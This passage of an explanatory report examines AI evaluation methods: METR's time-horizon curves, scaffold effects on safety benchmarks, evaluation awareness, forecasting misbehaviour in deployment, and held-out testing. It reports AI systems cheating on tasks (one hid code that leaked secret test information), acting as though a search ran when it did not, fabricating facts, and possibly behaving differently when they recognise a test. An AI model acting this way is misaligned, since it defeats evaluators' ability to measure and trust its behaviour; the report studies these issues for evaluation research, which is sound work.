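| 5.5 hours | 61% | 61% |
| 12 hours | 50% | 43% |
| 30 hours | 37% | 24% |

A failure on a five-minute task is about a quarter as likely under the steeper curve as under the flatter one, so even a few such failures pull the fit towards the flatter curve. The two curves cross at about 5.5 hours. Beyond that, the flatter curve is higher, so it falls to 50% at a longer task length. Longer tasks could correct this, but the suite had none above 30 hours.

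METR fits the slope of the curve as well as the horizon h, so a system's horizon can fall when it succeeds on more tasks. The curve has to match both the weighted number of successes and how they are spread between short and long tasks. Extra successes on short tasks make the curve steeper, which can lower h. If the slope were fixed, the curve would only have to match the weighted number of successes, and every extra success would raise h.

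This fall alone doesn't prove that the curve has the wrong form, because if the form were right, failures on short tasks would be evidence of a gentle slope, which would help to locate the horizon. But METR's plots show systems failing very easy tasks more often than the fitted curves predict, as if every task carried a small risk of failure whatever its length. The formula has no parameter for such a risk, so fitting it makes the slope gentler and shifts the horizon.

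In a January 2026 note on the limitations of its time-horizon measure, METR explained that its curve has only two parameters and can't fit the top and bottom separately, so better results on hard tasks can lower the 80% horizon. METR wrote that a more flexible curve would be better, but it had too few tasks to fit more parameters and wanted a method that readers could easily understand. It also had to refit the curve about 300,000 times, mostly to compute confidence intervals.

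METR had recently corrected a different fault that also made curves too flat. Until 3 March 2026, its software used regularisation that penalised steep slopes. METR removed the penalty by changing one setting, which lowered recent systems' 50% horizons by up to 20%. The fault was an estimation error rather than a structural one, because the penalty kept the software from finding the best-fitting values of h and β. The distortion from easy tasks remains even at those values.

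### Other curves for the same results

METR tried several alternatives to its curve. One gave every system the same slope. Another multiplied the predicted chance of success by 0.995, which allows for one failure in 200 on even the easiest task. Others approached certainty more slowly on short tasks, or were fitted by minimising squared error, which gives a surprising failure less influence on the fit. METR also tried methods that use no fixed formula, such as averaging results over tasks of similar length.

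For Opus 4.6, the reasonable alternatives differed by a factor of about 1.5 in the 50% horizon and 2 in the 80% horizon. Most gave a lower 50% horizon than the standard curve, and many gave a higher 80% horizon. Estimates for other systems generally changed less, because Opus 4.6's horizon was closest to the length of the suite's longest tasks and its curve had the least data to constrain it.

To compare the curves, METR left out one family of tasks at a time and checked how well each curve predicted the results on that family. The shared slope did best on both measures of error. METR's published figures imply that using the shared slope puts Opus 4.6's 50% horizon at about 8 hours 20 minutes, 30% below the standard estimate.

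METR takes this result to mean that estimating a separate slope for each system adds more noise than the extra detail justifies. The result doesn't show that all systems have the same slope, because having fewer parameters to estimate can improve predictions even when the slopes differ. Several other curves, including METR's standard one, predicted about equally well, so the test couldn't determine which form is right. It also couldn't check any curve beyond 30 hours.

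The curves differ more at low success rates, which may matter more for safety because an evaluator might worry about a system that can complete a dangerous project one time in five. The 20% horizon is h × 4^(1/β), which gives about 121 hours for the flatter curve in the table and 39 hours for the steeper one. Both horizons are longer than any task METR had.

### Which tasks, and how long they take people

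About 15% of the tasks were public, so METR also fitted its standard curve to the private ones alone. Most systems' 50% horizons changed by no more than 5% to 10%, but Claude Opus 4.6's fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Almost all of the drop came from the suite's five RE-Bench tasks, which are machine-learning research problems. On one of these, the success rate rose from 0% for Opus 4.5 to 100% for Opus 4.6.

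Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on the public tasks, and METR's simple checks found no sign that the system had memorised them. METR suspects the drop only shows how much a few tasks can matter. If so, the problem is sampling error rather than the shape of the curve.

The task lengths are also uncertain. METR estimates that 80% of individual human attempts fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates within a factor of four. Many of the longest tasks have only an expert's estimate. When METR enlarged the suite in January 2026, it had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more (METR, 2026).

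Noise in the recorded task lengths flattens the fitted curve. The longest recorded lengths are also probably overestimates, because overestimating a task's length makes it more likely to rank among the longest. METR expects the noise to raise the 50% horizons of the strongest systems and to lower 80% horizons generally. Capping every length at eight hours reduced recent 50% horizons by 10% to 15%.

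METR tried to estimate the full effect with a method called SIMEX. It added more noise to the task lengths, measured how the horizon changed, and extrapolated back to the horizon with no noise. The table gives the resulting 50% horizons for Opus 4.6. The last three values in the first column follow from METR's percentage changes.

| Curve | All tasks | All tasks, adjusted for noise | Private tasks, adjusted for noise |
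|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, separate slopes | 12h 0m | 7h 38m | 5h 20m |
| Standard with a 0.995 ceiling | about 11h 10m | 7h 4m | 5h 9m |
| Shared slope | about 8h 20m | 7h 51m | 5h 36m |
| Weibull, from survival analysis | about 11h 10m | 6h 49m | 5h 13m |

The four curves agree much better after the adjustment. The shared slope barely changes, perhaps because one system's noisy tasks can't flatten it much, and the others fall to about the same level. Some of the disagreement about the shape of the curve may therefore be due to errors in the task lengths. But METR warns against relying on these figures. When it added about as much noise as the data already contained, the 95% range of effects ran from no change to an increase of 150%.

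### What METR's intervals cover

METR computes its confidence intervals with a bootstrap, which repeatedly draws samples of task families, tasks and attempts from the existing data and refits the curve to each. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives the interval for Opus 4.6 as 5 to 66 hours. METR has responded to doubts about its curve by saying that reasonable alternatives generally give estimates inside these very wide intervals. It considers the choice of tasks a larger source of uncertainty than the choice of analysis.

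This reply is correct, but it doesn't show that the intervals account for both kinds of uncertainty. The top of the interval for Opus 4.6 is 13 times the bottom, so estimates from most alternative curves would fall inside it. This shows only that changing the curve moves the estimate less than changing the tasks might. METR refitted the same kind of curve to every bootstrap sample, so the interval doesn't allow for a curve of another shape.

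The upper limit of 66 hours depends on that shape. It is more than twice the length of the longest task, so it comes from extending the logistic curve beyond the data. METR warns on its page that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with this suite.

Using only private tasks and adjusting for noise each lower the estimate. Together they bring it to between 5 hours 9 minutes and 5 hours 36 minutes, barely above the original interval's lower limit. A new interval around any of these estimates would probably extend well below 5 hours. The noise adjustment is too uncertain to make these the best estimates, but they show that several modest changes in the same direction can move the estimate most of the way to that lower limit.

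Adding tasks will reduce the sampling error, so the choice of curve will matter more by comparison. When METR enlarged the suite in January, the upper limit of the interval for Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times. To account for the choice of curve, METR could run the bootstrap under several curves and publish all the intervals.

### How to score a system that cheats

For GPT-5.6 Sol, alternative treatments of the data gave estimates outside the interval. The system often cheated, which METR defines as exploiting bugs in the test or using methods the task forbids. In one case, its intermediate submissions contained hidden code that revealed information about the secret tests. METR detected a higher rate of cheating than for any other public system it had tested with the same agent software. It calculated the 50% horizon in three ways.

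| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

Counting a cheating attempt as a failure assumes that the system couldn't have solved the task honestly. Counting it as a success treats the exploit as equivalent to the work. Leaving it out assumes that cheating is unrelated to whether the system would have succeeded, which would be wrong if the system cheats mainly when it is stuck. Leaving these attempts out also removed all the data for several informative long tasks, which helps explain how tasks of at most 30 hours produced an upper limit of 11,400 hours, or nearly six years of full-time human work.

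The interval under the usual rule for counting cheating excludes both of the other estimates. It reflects variation between tasks but not METR's choice of rule, which changes the result by a factor of more than 20. METR doesn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement.

METR nevertheless judged that GPT-5.6 Sol couldn't fully automate AI research and hadn't reached OpenAI's Critical level. It based this judgment on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in capabilities. That conclusion may well be right, but the time horizon contributed little to it. OpenAI had to approve the post under a confidentiality agreement, though METR says it didn't change any conclusions because of the review.

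### Human time as a stand-in for difficulty

All the curves that METR compared measure a task's difficulty by the time it takes humans, which METR acknowledges is a very imperfect measure. In its January note, METR reports that horizons for visual computer tasks are 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software tasks, partly because AI systems perceive images poorly. On SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of paid programming jobs, OpenAI found no correlation between a job's price and a system's success, even though price should roughly reflect the hours of work.

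Within METR's own suite, human time predicts difficulty well overall but not evenly. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems. They started from the shared-slope curve, which had predicted held-out task families better than METR's standard curve on 11 of 12 measures. They then dropped the assumption that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of human time. One version used a flexible curve common to all systems, and a second also allowed individual tasks and families to be easier or harder than their length suggests.

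Difficulty was nearly flat for tasks of 2 to 30 minutes and close to a straight line elsewhere. Raising a horizon from 3 minutes to 30 therefore takes a much smaller gain in ability than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although METR's chart shows both as the same tenfold increase. Both of Nguyen and Fithian's versions predicted better than the shared-slope curve on all 12 measures. The improvement was too uncertain to establish for most individual systems, so the evidence comes mainly from pooling the systems.

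The estimates changed most for six systems with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, and some moved outside METR's original 95% intervals. These changes are an exception to METR's reply, although they concern older and weaker systems. For the strongest systems, the three curves nearly coincide. This is compatible with METR's result for Opus 4.6, because all three curves already use a shared slope, which avoids most of the distortion from easy tasks.

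Nguyen and Fithian found that a system's repeated attempts at a task have the same result more often than METR's formula implies. All attempts had the same result for 83% of system-task pairs, compared with about 60% expected from independent attempts with the fitted chances of success. METR reports a similar pattern for GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third and always failed on another third. If each attempt had been a coin toss, six attempts would all have had the same result on only about 3% of those tasks.

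The risk implied by a time horizon depends on whether a system's successes are spread evenly across projects or concentrated in some of them. Suppose a system has a 20% success rate on projects of a certain length. If every attempt had an independent 20% chance of success, the system would have an 89% chance of completing any given project at least once in ten tries. If it instead always completes a fifth of the projects and never completes the rest, repeated attempts add nothing. The average success rate is the same in both cases, so evaluators need results for individual tasks to distinguish them.

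Nguyen and Fithian's second version also estimates each system's ability without converting it into human time. After rescaling, these estimates match METR's published horizons with an R² of 0.996, more closely than the new horizons do. METR's numbers may therefore measure relative ability on the suite well even where they are wrong as lengths of time, but an evaluator who sets a limit at, for example, 40 hours of human work needs accurate lengths.

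### Trends hold up better than levels

Errors in the human times affect the level of the horizons more than their growth rate. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis posted on the forum LessWrong, allowed for uncertainty in each task's human time, which widened the intervals for the horizons by 14%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. The horizons' doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, because multiplying all the horizons by the same number does not change their growth rate.

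ErnestScribbler also included failed human attempts, which METR leaves out, and the horizons rose by 28% to 47%. METR had anticipated the direction of this change in its January note. When a person gives up after six hours, that suggests the task takes longer than six hours, but METR found that people often failed for irrelevant reasons. Correcting for noise lowers the strongest systems' horizons, while including failed attempts raises horizons, so the net error could go either way. ErnestScribbler couldn't test whether METR had assigned stronger people to harder tasks, which could also distort the doubling time.

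In January, METR's main defence was that the long-run trend matters most and that it never claimed precision for individual systems. The reanalyses largely support this. However, the defence doesn't help an evaluator decide whether one new system is dangerous, because that decision depends on the system's own horizon. It is also weaker for recent changes in the trend. Most of the alternative curves lower the horizons of the newest systems especially, and most long tasks lack measured human times, so an apparent acceleration could partly reflect errors on the suite's longest tasks.

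Other critics object more to the tasks than to the curve. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin argues that the tasks are unrealistic and that METR timed a small, biased sample of people. He points out that no system in METR's original study succeeded on more than 30% of the messiest half of the tasks, which are the ones most like real work. METR agrees that its tasks are cleaner than most jobs and that systems do worse on messy tasks.

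Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares extrapolated 80% horizons with success rates on work inside AI companies. He estimates that the extrapolations are 33 times too long for OpenAI and 41 times too long for Google. The shape of METR's curve can't explain gaps that large. The alternative shapes METR tried changed Opus 4.6's 80% horizon by a factor of about two, mostly upwards, which would widen the gaps. The gaps must come mainly from something else, perhaps the tasks, how each organisation measures human time, or the extrapolation.

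METR revised the suite in November 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents the new evaluations and includes an appendix of diagnostics for the time horizon. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report in MIT Technology Review, the update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, some of which test judgement as well as coding. In one task, AI systems designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of the evaluations useful.

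Longer tasks should help locate the horizons of the strongest systems, which the old suite could no longer do, but one curve may still not fit. Nguyen and Fithian warn that difficulty may flatten or steepen again beyond 30 hours, and that a check that assumes a straight line won't detect this. If systems fail at judgement tasks such as designing evaluations but succeed at coding tasks that take people just as long, no curve based on human time alone can predict both results.

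## Errors in carrying a result from test to use

Evaluators can grade every response correctly, combine the scores sensibly and still forecast the wrong failure rate, because an AI system may fail more or less often in use than under test. Their forecast rests on this equation:

rate in use = rate under test + D

Evaluators who report the test result as the rate in use have set D to zero, often without mentioning it.

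Further test runs can't show whether they were right, because the test results would look the same whether D were zero or 10 percentage points. A larger sample shrinks the error bar but not D, as with a mismatch between benchmark questions and real requests. To estimate D, evaluators need observations from use, or from conditions closer to use than the original test.

Reweighting the benchmarks can correct for a different mix of requests in use. But D also depends on the software around the system and on whether the system behaves differently when it recognises a test.

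### The same questions through different software

Most benchmarks send a prompt straight to a language model. Many products put a *scaffold* around it, which is software that makes several calls to the language model and assembles the results. Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, gave the same benchmark items to six leading AI systems directly and through three scaffolds:

- *ReAct* lets the system alternate between reasoning and simple tools, such as a calculator.
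- *Multi-agent* has a second copy of the system criticise the first answer, which the first copy may then revise once.
- *Map-reduce* has the system split the task into sub-questions, answers each in a separate call, and combines the answers in a final call.

The items came from BBQ (social bias), TruthfulQA, a set of sycophancy questions that test whether a system echoes the user's opinion, and a mix of XSTest and OR-Bench with harmful requests to refuse and harmless ones to answer. Gringras preregistered his hypotheses and main analysis, but he added the sycophancy questions later, after realising that his original items didn't measure sycophancy. After exclusions, he had 60,112 scored responses.

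In the pooled data, 75.9% of direct responses were safe, compared with 68.6% under map-reduce. That drop of 7.3 percentage points (95% interval 6.4 to 8.1) amounts to about one extra failure for every 14 cases. The other two scaffolds each lowered the rate by 0.8 points, within the 2 points that Gringras had chosen in advance as negligible. The table breaks down the changes in percentage points, with negative numbers meaning less safe.

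| Benchmark | ReAct | Multi-agent | Map-reduce |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBQ | −0.2 | −7.6 | −8.3 |
| TruthfulQA | +0.6 | +4.1 | −19.3 |
| Sycophancy | +0.3 | +2.1 | +0.2 |
| XSTest and OR-Bench | −5.2 | −0.5 | +6.7 |
| All four | −0.8 | −0.8 | −7.3 |

The multi-agent scaffold looks harmless overall because gains on TruthfulQA and sycophancy cancel most of a large loss on BBQ. Effects also cancel between systems. On the sycophancy questions, map-reduce lowered Claude Opus 4.6's share of non-sycophantic answers from 49.0% to 32.2% and raised Llama 4's from 11.0% to 29.8%. The average over five systems rose by 0.4 points, which would be a poor forecast for either of them. (Gemini 3 Pro had no usable sycophancy results.)

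Gringras also found that the choice of benchmark accounted for 15.1% of the variance in the results, the AI system for 1.5% and the scaffold for 0.5%. The interaction between system and benchmark accounted for another 1.9%, between scaffold and benchmark for 1.5%, and between system and scaffold for 0.5%. Most of the rest was variation between individual responses when the benchmark, system and scaffold were all the same.

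The 0.5% share of variance for scaffolds can hide a seven-point drop in safety, even before any effects cancel. Each response scores either 0 or 1, and with about 74% of them safe, their variance is 0.74 × 0.26, or 0.19. The four pooled rates (75.9%, 75.1%, 75.0% and 68.6%) have a variance of about 0.0009, which is less than half a percent of 0.19. The differences are much larger for particular pairs of model and benchmark. DeepSeek V3.2's score on TruthfulQA varied by 47.5 points between its best and worst configurations. The benchmark's large share of the variance mostly reflects differences in how hard the benchmarks are to pass. Systems answered 91% of BBQ items correctly when asked directly but resisted sycophancy only 34% of the time.

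Some of the map-reduce drop comes from the benchmarks' question format. Three of the four are multiple-choice, and the scaffold usually lost the answer options when it split up a question. In a sample of 150 runs, 75 inputs to the splitting step contained options, but at each sub-question position (first, second and so on), at most 5 inputs did. The call that combined the answers received the options again. When Gringras restored the options at every step, on 200 items from BBQ and TruthfulQA, Opus 4.6 regained 91% of its loss, GPT-5.2 regained 40%, and Llama 4 regained none.

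In a separate experiment, he removed the answer options from the questions. The share of non-sycophantic answers rose from 33.7% to 53.3%, and the BBQ score from 94.3% to 99.2%. A language model graded the open-ended answers, while a program matched the multiple-choice ones to a key, so the difference in grading may account for part of the gap.

The one extra failure in 14 therefore applies to these items and this scaffold, and probably wouldn't carry over to a product whose users never supply lettered options. The study is better evidence that D varies between combinations of system, scaffold and task, so evaluators can't apply an average D to a new product. The scaffolds were also simplified versions of commercial ones, and Gringras built the evaluation software mainly with Opus 4.6, one of the systems tested. Leaving out Opus reduces the map-reduce drop to 5.6 points.

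He also estimated how well a system's average safety score would hold up under a different choice of benchmarks and scaffolds, on a scale from 0 (not at all) to 1 (perfectly). The estimate was 0.25, with an interval from 0 to 0.88. The calculation included only five systems, so the average could be nearly useless or quite good, and it is a weak basis for a release decision.

### When a system recognises a test

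*Evaluation awareness* is an AI system's recognition that it is being tested. If that recognition changes how the system behaves, the failure rate depends on a variable that the usual measurement model leaves out.

Suppose the system fails at a rate of p₁ when it takes the situation to be a test and p₀ when it doesn't. Let q_test be the share of test cases that it takes to be tests, and q_use the share of real cases that it mistakes for tests. If nothing else differs between test and use, then

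D = (q_test − q_use) × (p₀ − p₁)

For example, a system might fail 1% of the time when it recognises a test and 5% of the time when it doesn't. If it recognises 80% of tests and mistakes 5% of real cases for tests, it will fail 1.8% of the time under test and 4.8% in use. The difference, D, is (0.80 − 0.05) × (5 − 1), or 3 percentage points. Evaluators who fit a single failure rate to the test results will get 1.8%, and that rate will fit the results well. Similarly, if a system is uniformly more cautious under test, a fitted trait value can include that extra caution.

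In the formula, awareness biases the forecast only if the system suspects it is being tested at different rates in tests and in real use, and also behaves differently when it suspects this. Researchers have much better evidence for the difference in rates than for the difference in behaviour.

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, had OpenAI's GPT-5.2 classify transcripts of its own work as tests or real use. It labelled 98.9% to 100% of transcripts from conventional evaluations as tests, compared with 5.4% of real ChatGPT conversations. It seemed to base most of its judgements on obvious features of format, such as exam-style questions. GPT-5.2 mentioned being evaluated much less often in the reasoning it wrote while working. It did so in 1.2% to 26.8% of samples from two groups of alignment evaluations, which test for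 misbehaviour such as scheming, and in 0.018% of real conversations.

Asking a system to classify a transcript afterwards measures whether it can recognise a test when asked. Searching its reasoning for mentions of testing measures whether it raised the subject itself. Neither method directly measures q_test, the share of cases in which the system, while responding, took the situation to be a test.

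The UK's AI Security Institute used both methods in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026). The researchers tested whether four systems, acting as research assistants in a simulated AI company, would sabotage safety research. A grader flagged a few cases, but people who reviewed a sample of them found only false alarms. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5 often refused the tasks, and a refusal gives little opportunity to observe sabotage.

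To find out what lets AI systems recognise a test, Souly and colleagues took records of their own staff's work with Claude Code, a coding assistant, had a language model summarise the tasks, and ran the same tasks in their simulation. If a system can tell the simulated versions from the originals, the environment must look artificial. The systems mostly couldn't tell them apart. Given one transcript of each kind, the best system, Opus 4.5, picked out the simulation 62% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The systems were considerably better at telling the sabotage scenarios from the staff's real work, and their reasoning often mentioned how sensitive and high-stakes those scenarios were.

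This distinction between environment and task matters for D. If people gave the system equally sensitive tasks in real use, it would presumably grow suspicious there too, q_use would rise towards q_test, and the bias would shrink. Souly and colleagues make much the same argument, but point out that systems probably do few such tasks at present. A better simulation can't make these tasks more common in real use.

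In the sabotage tests, Opus 4.5 mentioned that it might be in a test in 12.7% of cases without reasoning and 17.1% with reasoning, compared with 26.5% and 36.3% for Sonnet 4.5. GPT-5 never mentioned it, but the institute couldn't read GPT-5's reasoning, so the zero means little. These rates are averages over several versions of each conversation, because the language model running the test could go back and try again when the system refused or grew suspicious. Counting only the final versions gives a lower rate.

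Souly and colleagues conclude that they have some evidence against a tendency to sabotage, but they note its limits. A system might sabotage research only when it is very confident that nobody would notice, or only under some condition the tests didn't include. They tested a limited set of scenarios and one route to harm. They also regard their methods for measuring awareness as immature, and expect more capable systems to recognise such tests more easily.

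### Awareness that a system doesn't mention

Developers publish *system cards*, documents that describe the tests they ran on a new AI system, and several now include how often the system mentioned being under evaluation. A fall in this number can mislead readers into thinking that newer systems recognise evaluations less often. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites results from the AI Security Institute that Anthropic published in a 2026 system card. Claude Opus 4.6 mentioned being under evaluation in 2.3% of cases, down from 11.0% for Opus 4.5. But when the institute asked afterwards whether the interaction had been an evaluation, Opus 4.6 identified 45.5% of the evaluations and Opus 4.5 only 12.5%.

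Researchers have hoped to detect a model's unspoken awareness of being tested from its *activations*, the numbers it computes internally while producing text. Checking such a method requires knowing when the model really recognised a test. To create cases where this was known, Donnelly and colleagues trained a language model, Qwen3.5-27B, to put a section sign (§) in its answer whenever it took a prompt to be an evaluation, and to leave the subject out of its reasoning. They then tried three families of methods for reading activations, including ten versions of one and 22 of another. None consistently predicted better than chance when the sign would appear.

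The sign may be an imperfect label. It appeared in 99.7% of answers to MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, but in only 5.0% of answers to HarmBench, below the 14.8% for conversations with real users. Before the training, the same language model mentioned an evaluator's intentions in 14.0% of its HarmBench answers, so the sign could be missing some of the recognition that matters most for safety. When the instructions explicitly said that the model was being evaluated, the sign appeared in 94.3% of HarmBench answers. Donnelly and colleagues consider their set-up easy in several respects, since the trained model relied on conspicuous cues. But they built the detection methods on the original model, and methods tailored to a particular model might do better.

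Evidence is mixed on whether recognising a test changes a system's behaviour. Donnelly and colleagues cite Abdelnabi and Salem, who strengthened or weakened test awareness inside several systems and found that safety-relevant behaviour changed in different directions for different systems. Schoen and colleagues added or removed thoughts about evaluation in a system's reasoning, which changed how often it took covert actions. Knecht and colleagues made similar edits to open-weight systems and found small effects at most. Evaluators therefore can't assume the size or even the sign of p₀ − p₁, and high awareness doesn't by itself show that a test result is too favourable.

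### Comparing forecasts with real traffic

A developer can estimate D directly by forecasting failure rates before a release and counting failures afterwards. Williams and colleagues did this at OpenAI for 20 kinds of misbehaviour in ChatGPT. They sampled real conversations with the previous system, removed its last response, and had the new system write a replacement. A grader labelled the replacements, and the share showing each kind of misbehaviour became its forecast rate. After the release, the same grader labelled the new system's real responses.

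This approach largely avoids artificial prompts. It also reduces evaluation awareness. On all three measures the researchers tried, rates in the simulated conversations were within a factor of 2.6 of those in real traffic.

The main test was the release of GPT-5.4 in March 2026, with about 700,000 real conversations for comparison. The researchers registered forecasts before the release and revised them afterwards, when they improved the simulation. They finalised the revised forecasts on 20 April, the day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. They analysed three earlier releases only in retrospect. The table gives some of the results, in cases per 100,000 responses.

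| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Fabricating facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| "Calculator hacking" | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The forecast for tool results accurately predicted that the rate would triple. The largest error was for *calculator hacking*, in which the system uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as though it had run a search. This was about 21 times as common as forecast. Five of the 20 forecasts were wrong by more than a factor of two, and all five were too low, which is more dangerous for a safety claim than being too high.

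Across three releases, the forecasts and the real rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. Some faults are hundreds of times as common as others, so any method that uses a rough estimate of how common each one is will get a high correlation. A harder test is to compare the forecasts with the assumption that each rate will stay where it was for the previous system. For GPT-5.4, simulation was more accurate than that assumption on 11 of 20 faults, but its average score was no better. In the published rates, the median error is a factor of about 1.5 for both methods. Simulation helped mainly with the 11 faults whose rates changed by at least half, and was more accurate on 8 of them.

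Simulation did better against OpenAI's existing evaluations, which use real prompts that had made earlier systems misbehave. For kinds of disallowed content whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, simulation correctly predicted the direction of change in 12 of 13 cases, compared with 7 for the existing evaluations. It estimated GPT-5.4's rates more accurately for 6 of 9 faults. But the researchers corrected an error in this comparison after seeing the outcomes, so they don't treat it as confirmatory. The forecasts made before the release didn't significantly beat either alternative.

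Williams and colleagues also split up the error. They had GPT-5.4 rewrite responses in conversations from its own period of use, which gives a rate between the forecast and the real one:

forecast / real rate = (forecast / rewritten rate) × (rewritten rate / real rate)

The first ratio reflects changes in what people talked about, and the second reflects differences between the simulation and the product. The second accounted for most of the largest errors. With a perfect simulation, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect that they generated the responses through different software from the product's, and say they have since fixed this. If so, much of the difference between the simulation and the product was an engineering problem, although they haven't yet tested the fix on another release.

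The rate of a typical fault in use also varied more over one system's time in use than it changed from one system to the next, although OpenAI updated the system's instructions during that time. A value of D from one fortnight may not hold a few months later. The traffic excludes business customers, programmers using the API, conversations with attached files, and users who hadn't agreed to share their data.

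Outsiders can't sample ChatGPT's traffic, so the researchers repeated the exercise with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. The average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to a factor of 2.44. These forecasts correctly predicted which of two systems would have more of a given fault 63.9% of the time. This accuracy is useful to an outside auditor but too low for checking a threshold.

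Agents are harder to simulate because their actions depend on files and services that may have changed. OpenAI had a language model imitate tool responses for about 120,000 of its employees' coding sessions. When this simulator could consult the original session, the code as it was then, and records of past tool responses, another language model could no longer tell simulated sessions from real ones. Realistic simulations don't guarantee accurate rates, and OpenAI has not yet published a comparison of forecasts with outcomes for these agents.

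### Faults too rare or too well hidden to count

Even a perfect simulation can miss a rare failure if it includes too few conversations. Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations. A sample of 1 million has only about a 10% chance of including it. If evaluators see no failures in n conversations, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/n, so 1 million conversations without a failure are compatible with a rate of 3 per million. At that rate, a service that handles 100 million conversations would have about 300 failures.

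The limits are looser for faults nobody has thought to look for. The researchers' audit of GPT-5.4's real conversations found no new kind of misbehaviour, but they claim only that none occurred more often than about 2.9 times per 100,000. Even this assumes that the audit finds every new fault that appears at least ten times. A fault that occurred once per 100,000 would appear about seven times in 700,000 conversations and could go unnoticed. As evidence that the audit works, they report that it would have found calculator hacking before GPT-5.1 was released. Calculator hacking is a single, fairly common fault, and they identified it in retrospect.

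A fault that the grader can't see is a bigger problem. If the grader catches only a tenth of cases, the upper limit from a clean sample rises from 3/n to 30/n, and if it catches none, there is no limit. Comparing forecasts with real traffic wouldn't reveal this, because the same grader produces both numbers, and they could agree perfectly even if it missed the fault both times. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that detecting deception often depends on a system's reasoning showing its intent, and that future systems' reasoning may be less revealing.

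One suggestion for faults that are merely rare is to sample more of the conversations where trouble is likely, then correct the estimate for the uneven sampling. This would take far fewer conversations than uniform sampling if evaluators can guess where the trouble is. It wouldn't help if a new system can do things the old one couldn't, because the old conversations may contain no situation in which the new fault could appear.

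## Testing a suite on benchmarks, tasks and systems it was not fitted to

Most evaluators have no real user traffic to check a forecast against. They can still run held-out tests, which check the suite's predictions against results they left out of calibration. How much they learn depends on how much those results differ from the ones they calibrated on.

### What each way of holding results out can find

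Evaluators can hold out individual responses at random, whole families of tasks, whole benchmarks, all systems from one developer, or every system released after a certain date. The table lists these designs in rough order of distance from the calibration set.

| Held out | Error it can reveal | Shared with the calibration set, so any error in it goes unnoticed |
|---|---|---|
| Random responses | A formula too simple or too flexible for the existing data | Sources of prompts, graders, question formats and systems |
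| Task families | Difficulty that depends on the kind of task as well as on the suite's measure of difficulty | Range of difficulty, scoring method and systems |
| Benchmarks | A trait or failure rate that doesn't carry over to another kind of request | Systems, and often the grader and question format |
| Developers or model families | Grader error rates or item difficulties that differ between families | Benchmarks, and training methods that all developers use at the time |
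| Later systems | A relation between scores and behaviour that changes as training methods change | Benchmarks, graders and test conditions |

A held-out test can reveal an error only if the error affects the held-out results differently from the calibration results. If a grader misses a third of the unsafe responses in both, the suite may predict the held-out grades accurately and still be wrong about how many responses are unsafe. None of the five designs can detect a change in behaviour between test and use, because the held-out results also come from tests. METR's leave-one-family-out check had a similar limit, because none of the held-out tasks took longer than 30 hours.

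Larger blocks also give fewer independent tests. A suite with 5,000 prompts in eight benchmarks provides only eight tests of whether it can predict a new benchmark. Even if it passes all eight, and the benchmarks are a random sample of possible ones, it could still fail on up to 31% of new benchmarks (the 95% upper confidence limit).

### How a random split can pass a faulty suite

Suppose a suite has three benchmarks of 200 harmful requests each. An assistant gives 4 unsafe responses on the first, 8 on the second, and 60 on the third, which hides the requests in stories. The evaluators assume that the assistant has one failure rate for all harmful requests and estimate it at 72 in 600, or 12%.

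To check this, they randomly split the 600 responses in half and use one half to predict the other. A typical split might put 34 unsafe responses in the first half and 38 in the second, so they predict 11.3% and observe 12.7%. The suite passes because each half contains the three benchmarks in roughly equal proportions. The evaluators then leave out one benchmark at a time and predict its failure rate from the other two.

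| Benchmark left out | Predicted failure rate | Observed failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| First | 17% | 2% |
| Second | 16% | 4% |
| Stories | 3% | 30% |

All three predictions fail. The last failure is the dangerous one because evaluators with only the first two benchmarks would report a rate of 3%, with a 95% interval of about 1.3% to 4.7%, and would pass the assistant under a 5% limit.

The evaluators could repair the suite by giving each of the three benchmarks its own failure rate. The suite would then pass a random-split test on each one, but it would make no prediction for a fourth. To make one, the evaluators would have to know what makes the stories harder to refuse and whether the new requests have the same property.

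Researchers who work on safety benchmarks often use the random design, and some acknowledge its limits. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) used about 60% of the prompts from each safety benchmark to fit a safety patch for fine-tuned language models, and the other 40% to score it. The paper states that this measures generalisation within the suite and doesn't test transfer to prompts from elsewhere. Replacing only the harmless prompts used in the fitting with ones from another dataset could reverse the sign of some results, so the source of the prompts did matter.

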